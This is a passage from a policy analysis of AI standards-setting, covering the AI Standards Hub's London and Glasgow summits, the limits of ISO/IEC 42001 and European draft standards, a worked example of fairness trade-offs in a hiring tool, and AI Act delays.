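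Two years is a much fairer test than six months. The order form mentions case studies, in-depth interviews and impact evaluation. A case study could follow one comment from a workshop to the published text, which a satisfaction survey cannot do. Apparently for this evaluation, DSIT invited people to complete a 15-minute survey on how the Hub supports engagement, awareness, training and collaboration. More than 15 months after awarding the contract, DSIT does not appear to have published any results.

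### The London and Glasgow summits

The Hub's two global summits give some indirect evidence of whom it brings in. It held the first in London in March 2025 and advertised inclusion and equitable participation among the topics (AI Standards Hub, 2025). Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave a video address, and a panel then discussed how to bring human rights into AI standards. The panel included Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, two organisations that campaign on digital rights and free expression. Gbenga Sesan of Paradigm Initiative, which works on digital rights across Africa, also took part.

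Later that day, a panel on regional inclusion discussed why some regions have had little role in standards work. Its speakers came from Kenya's standards body, a Brazilian software association, a South Korean university, the Tony Blair Institute and BSI. The organisers scheduled nothing else at the same time as either panel.

The Glasgow summit in March 2026 was mainly about measurement and assurance. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office had a slot on the main stage straight after the welcome, but the session on human rights was in a smaller room, during a long workshop on AI assurance in the main one. The human rights session's speakers were from BSI, a legal and ethics consultancy, an AI start-up, an association of AI ethicists and the UN human rights office. None came from a campaigning organisation like the three on the London panel.

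In Glasgow, the research programme Responsible AI UK ran a workshop on involving users and other affected people in evaluating AI systems. Another project exhibited tools to help people without AI expertise audit these systems. This work could make testing more responsive to the public, but it does not give the public a part in writing the standards that testers use.

The speaker lists changed in a similar way. The table groups the 62 people listed for London and the 67 for Glasgow by their main affiliation at the time.

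| Affiliation | London 2025 | Glasgow 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Turing, BSI, NPL and UKAS | 12 | 17 |
| Companies, business associations and industry-backed bodies | 5 | 15 |
| Digital rights organisations | 3 | 0 |
| Other non-profits and think tanks | 7 | 3 |
| Governments, international bodies, universities and others | 35 | 32 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The London figure for business includes the Linux Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, which are non-profits with corporate members, and a few speakers have more than one job. However these cases are classified, business gained speakers and civil society lost them. Neither list includes anyone from a consumer group or a trade union, although both have been active in the European committee.

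The change of theme probably explains much of this. A summit about assurance needs people who sell it, buy it or have to pass an audit, and the Glasgow speakers included staff from Deloitte, AstraZeneca and several testing firms. Two events are too few to show a trend. Even so, this is a step back for an organisation that calls empowering underrepresented groups core to its mission, because the Hub and its co-organisers chose the theme as well as the speakers.

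An event programme shows who spoke, but not who attended, whom they met or whether any of them later applied to join ART/1. In Glasgow, the AI Standards Hub limited in-person attendance to invited guests and streamed the sessions for everyone else. A charity that couldn't afford the journey could watch the talks, but a newcomer watching at home had little chance of meeting the people who run the committees.

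## How far standards can protect safety and rights

Newcomers benefit most from a seat on a standards committee when the committee can decide the questions they care about. Committees often can't decide questions about AI and rights, or don't think they should.

### What committees can settle

Committees are good at agreeing on definitions and measurement methods. ISO/IEC 5259-1, the data quality standard, gives a hospital and its software supplier a shared vocabulary for discussing a dataset. Another document in iTeh's catalogue of JTC 21's work describes how to deal with unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. Two testers who follow the same method on the same system should get similar results, which lets a customer compare products.

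Standards can also specify what a company has to record. JTC 21 is drafting a standard on logging, and others on transparency and human oversight, according to a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Seemingly technical choices about record-keeping can affect the right to an effective remedy, according to Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer organisation. Galvagna (2023) reports her view in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper on European AI standards from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society. If a bank keeps no record of why its system refused a loan, the customer will struggle to challenge the refusal.

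Setting limits is harder. David Filip, who convenes an international working group on trustworthy AI, told Galvagna that his group first defines a quality such as robustness and then works out how to measure it. He thinks it makes sense for a law to require a certain level of that quality only after both steps are done. Older product laws often limited simpler things. The EU's law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels.

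### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check whether its controls work and correct what goes wrong. An auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether it meets these requirements. The auditor doesn't test each product against a maximum level of error or bias, because the standard doesn't set one.

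A company that sells software for screening job applications might discover that the software passes fewer women than men, record why its managers consider the difference acceptable, and review the decision every year. The company could deserve its certificate even if a competitor without one had a fairer product.

A buyer can learn from the certificate that someone at the company is responsible for finding problems, and that there are records to ask for. But a buyer who wants to know whether the software is accurate or fair needs results from tests of the software itself, preferably on applicants like the buyer's own.

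EN 18286 is closer to product law but has the same limit, because it also sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### A hiring tool with equal error rates

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to shortlist applicants from two groups of 100 people. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

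| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so its maker has some reason to call it fair. But applicants from A are almost twice as likely to be selected. A manager who interviews the shortlist will also find that a third of those from B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from A, and may start to distrust candidates from B.

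Both gaps come from the difference in qualifications. If *p* is the qualified share of a group, the tool selects 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of that group. The share of selected people who are qualified is 0.8*p* divided by that total. Both figures rise with *p*, so they differ between A and B whenever the error rates are equal. A tool that never passed an unqualified applicant would make the two shortlists equally reliable, but it would still select more people from A.

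The employer can close either gap by treating the groups differently. The shortlists would be equally reliable if the tool still passed 16 qualified people from B but only two of B's 80 unqualified applicants. Unqualified applicants from A would then be four times as likely to pass as those from B. To select 45 people from each group without changing the result for A, the tool would have to pass at least 25 unqualified applicants from B, even if it passed every qualified one.

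A standard can require the maker to calculate and disclose all these figures, and to explain how it decided who counts as "qualified". That explanation matters a lot if the label comes from an employer's past hiring decisions. Deciding which gap is acceptable is a legal and political choice, and more measurement won't settle it. One person may care most that equally qualified people have the same chance, and another that employers stop excluding a group they have long excluded.

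James Davenport, who represents BSI in JTC 21, described a similar problem to Galvagna. He pointed out that no UK or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of each gender, match the pool of applicants or follow some other pattern. Programmers still have to choose, because "no answer is not good enough for a computer programme". He thought it unreasonable for policymakers to ask standards bodies to make a decision that the policymakers had not made themselves.

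The European drafts leave much of this choice to companies. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the draft standard on bias as covering, among other things, bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider that specified equal error rates could therefore report that the hiring tool had no unwanted bias of this kind.

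The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Providers must set objective criteria for the risks they will accept. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

### Filling gaps in the law or helping companies comply

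The Hub discussed this problem in a series of workshops on AI in recruitment and employment. Nala explains in *Updates from our AI in recruitment and employment workshop series* that the organisers asked people from industry, universities and trade unions what standards should do. A standard could fill gaps in the law or give detailed guidance on complying with existing law.

Participants noted that fewer UK laws cover relations between recruiters and candidates than between employers and employees. Employees also have better access to unions, collective agreements and employment tribunals. Some participants therefore thought a standard could spread good practice in recruitment faster than regulation. Others opposed standards written specifically for recruiters and employers, because a standards committee would have to make ethical judgements that they thought were not its job. One anonymous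 respondent warned of "displacing value-laden decisions with technocratic decisions" without involving the people affected.

The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so Nala is wrong to describe a similar gap in EU law on the grounds that hiring tools fall outside the high-risk category. A European standard on hiring would therefore support detailed legal requirements, while a British one would have to rely on more general law.

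Helping companies comply with the law is the easier role to defend, but standards can give only limited help with the hiring tool because UK law doesn't specify the right shortlist. A British standard could still require employers to disclose both gaps and explain in writing why they accepted them. Regulators and tribunals could then examine those disclosures and explanations, and the committee would not have to decide for them what is acceptable.

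### Who should make the choice

Galvagna argues that neither the AI Act nor its standards are likely to settle such questions. European product law is meant to leave political decisions to EU institutions and technical ones to standards bodies. But the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and "acceptable" risk without setting a threshold for either. Lawmakers appeared to expect the standards to supply the detail, while the experts writing the standards thought lawmakers should.

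Ansgar Koene, another BSI representative, told Galvagna that experts "dance around" these terms because they feel they "do not have the right" to define them. Filip said a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but it can't decide how much privacy workers should give up to avoid injury. If neither lawmakers nor committees decide, each company has to decide for itself.

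Galvagna interviewed only a few people, before the Act was final. The argument has still held up well, because the final Act kept the vague wording and the 2026 draft on risk management still leaves providers to set the acceptable level of risk.

Others want the standards themselves to do more to protect rights. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, argues that standards can become regulation in practice when laws refer to them. Its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) criticises biometric standards that lack safeguards against bias and interception standards that make surveillance easier. It also objects to AI standards that refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms, because people's protection then depends on where they live. It adds that even standards that address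 rights often cover only a few of them or use words like "ethics" and "trust" instead.

This is a good argument against treating technical choices as neutral, and it is strongest in countries whose own laws are weak. International norms would also give a committee a firmer basis for its decisions than its members' opinions. But they would not solve the hiring problem, because the right to non-discrimination does not set a numerical threshold.

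Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Patricia Shaw of Beyond Reach Consulting propose taking the most contested subjects away from the standards bodies, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The European Commission would oversee common specifications where people's interests conflict with the provider's, or where protecting them is politically controversial. Yeung wants the Commission to draft these specifications through a more open and participatory process.

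Under this proposal, a public authority would be answerable for the choice. But many products would need both tracks. A hiring tool, for example, needs an agreed technical method for counting errors and a political decision about how unequal its outcomes may be. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for sorting projects. The Commission would also be deciding a question that elected legislators had left open. The Commission recently defended the confidentiality of JTC 21's papers to the European Ombudsman, so it might not run a much more open process without new rules.

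For now, the AI Act treats common specifications as a fallback. The Commission can adopt them if standards arrive late (Springlex, 2024), fail to meet its request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the Commission must neither have cited a harmonised standard covering the relevant requirements nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period. JTC 21 has been late, but the Commission can still argue that the missing standards are on their way.

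In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) described its power over standards as reviewing them once drafted and deciding whether to endorse them. It can therefore refuse to cite a standard that leaves companies too much freedom, but it can't add the missing limits itself.

The Commission has since proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which is not yet law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach's (2026) analysis for the think tank OpenForum Europe, covers common specifications and new transparency and inclusivity requirements.

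### What wider participation would fix

More consumer representatives would help most where companies choose the cheaper technical option. Giovannini told Galvagna about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC brought evidence from burns specialists that existing practice was unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep it, in her view because safer materials cost more. ANEC might have won if it had had more allies on the national committees that vote.

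She also described a European standard for lifts, drafted mostly by experts from five large manufacturers. They chose a button colour contrast too low for visually impaired people. ANEC could not change this, but the Commission refused to cite the standard because it did not meet accessibility requirements. So official scrutiny can sometimes protect people when participation has failed.

Newcomers can also spot things specialists miss. Koene chaired a group on algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international engineering association that writes standards. Participants without a computing background suggested annexes on cultural differences and on how different legal systems treat bias, which the standard would otherwise have lacked.

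Commenting on a draft standard often changes little of the text. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who works on standards for ETUC, commented on a 60-page standard and found his organisation's suggestions in a single footnote. This may not show that anyone excluded him, since Filip said that even industry experts are lucky if their contributions survive in one to three lines.

Wider participation would help much less with the choice between the hiring tool's two gaps. Davenport did not think having civil society organisations available would help interpret the Act's vaguer requirements. A committee split equally between companies and charities would still have no mandate from voters, but the charities could insist that the standard require companies to disclose the choice, so that others could challenge it.

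### The Seoul Statement

The international standards bodies now accept that human rights have a place in their work. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issued the Seoul Statement at a summit that drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries. According to Coalition for Sustainable AI's *A look back at the AI Standards Summit (December 2-3)*, they made four pledges:

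- to consider social as well as technical questions when developing standards, including effects on the environment
- to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community for developing and applying standards
- to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on building AI skills and capacity

The statement is separate from the Seoul Declaration, which governments adopted in May 2024, although a session description for the Hub's Glasgow summit confuses the two.

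A standards body could keep a promise to deepen understanding without changing any of its standards. The Global Network Initiative welcomed the statement as an important first step, but said that the bodies now had to turn it into concrete standards. The Glasgow summit held a session on human rights three months later, but the summit had no power to change any standard.

### Late standards and the AI Act's new dates

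In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard available for the Act, and the rest were still in development. The risk management draft had come out in English only that June.

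JTC 21 might have finished sooner by relying more on international work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that in 2024 the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the particular European context. An existing document in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* gives organisations guidance on managing AI risk. But DIN's description of the European draft explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations face, a focus the Commission had criticised in ISO/IEC 42001. The slower route probably gave the committee a better chance of protecting rights in this case.

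EU legislators responded to the delays by postponing the rules for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays to common specifications, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

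Job applicants in the EU will therefore wait 16 months longer for these protections. Some could wait much longer, because a hiring tool for private employers that first goes on sale before December 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The late arrival of standards, which are voluntary, has helped delay compulsory rules.

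The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to most civil society groups, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. That seems right for standards. JTC 21 can use the extra months to finish its drafts, but the delay doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

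### Standards for advanced models

Unlike a hiring tool, which does one job, a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots can do thousands, including some its developer never tested. Developers also often replace models within months. If a committee chose a specific test for dangerous abilities at the start of a three-year project, the test could be out of date by publication, because the leading models might all have become too capable for it to measure or acquired abilities it didn't cover.

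A standard can require developers to test a model before release, record the results and give a named person the authority to stop the release. These process rules will still make sense several models later. But they are close to what ISO/IEC 42001 already requires, and a developer could follow all of them and still release an unsafe model.

The committees' work on testing is easiest to apply where the task is clear. For example, JTC 21 is drafting methods for evaluating computer vision, where testers can often count a system's mistakes by comparing its output with human labels. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more broadly and includes a part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A common method would make red-teaming results easier to compare, but whether testers find problems would still depend on their skill, time and access to the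 model.

The European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but, unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity.

Much of the code also concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information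 and computing power. The report concentrates on how to allocate the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

The Commission also organised the drafting of the code separately from JTC 21, so a charity that had spent its limited time joining that committee would have gained no say over the EU's main guidance for the most advanced models.
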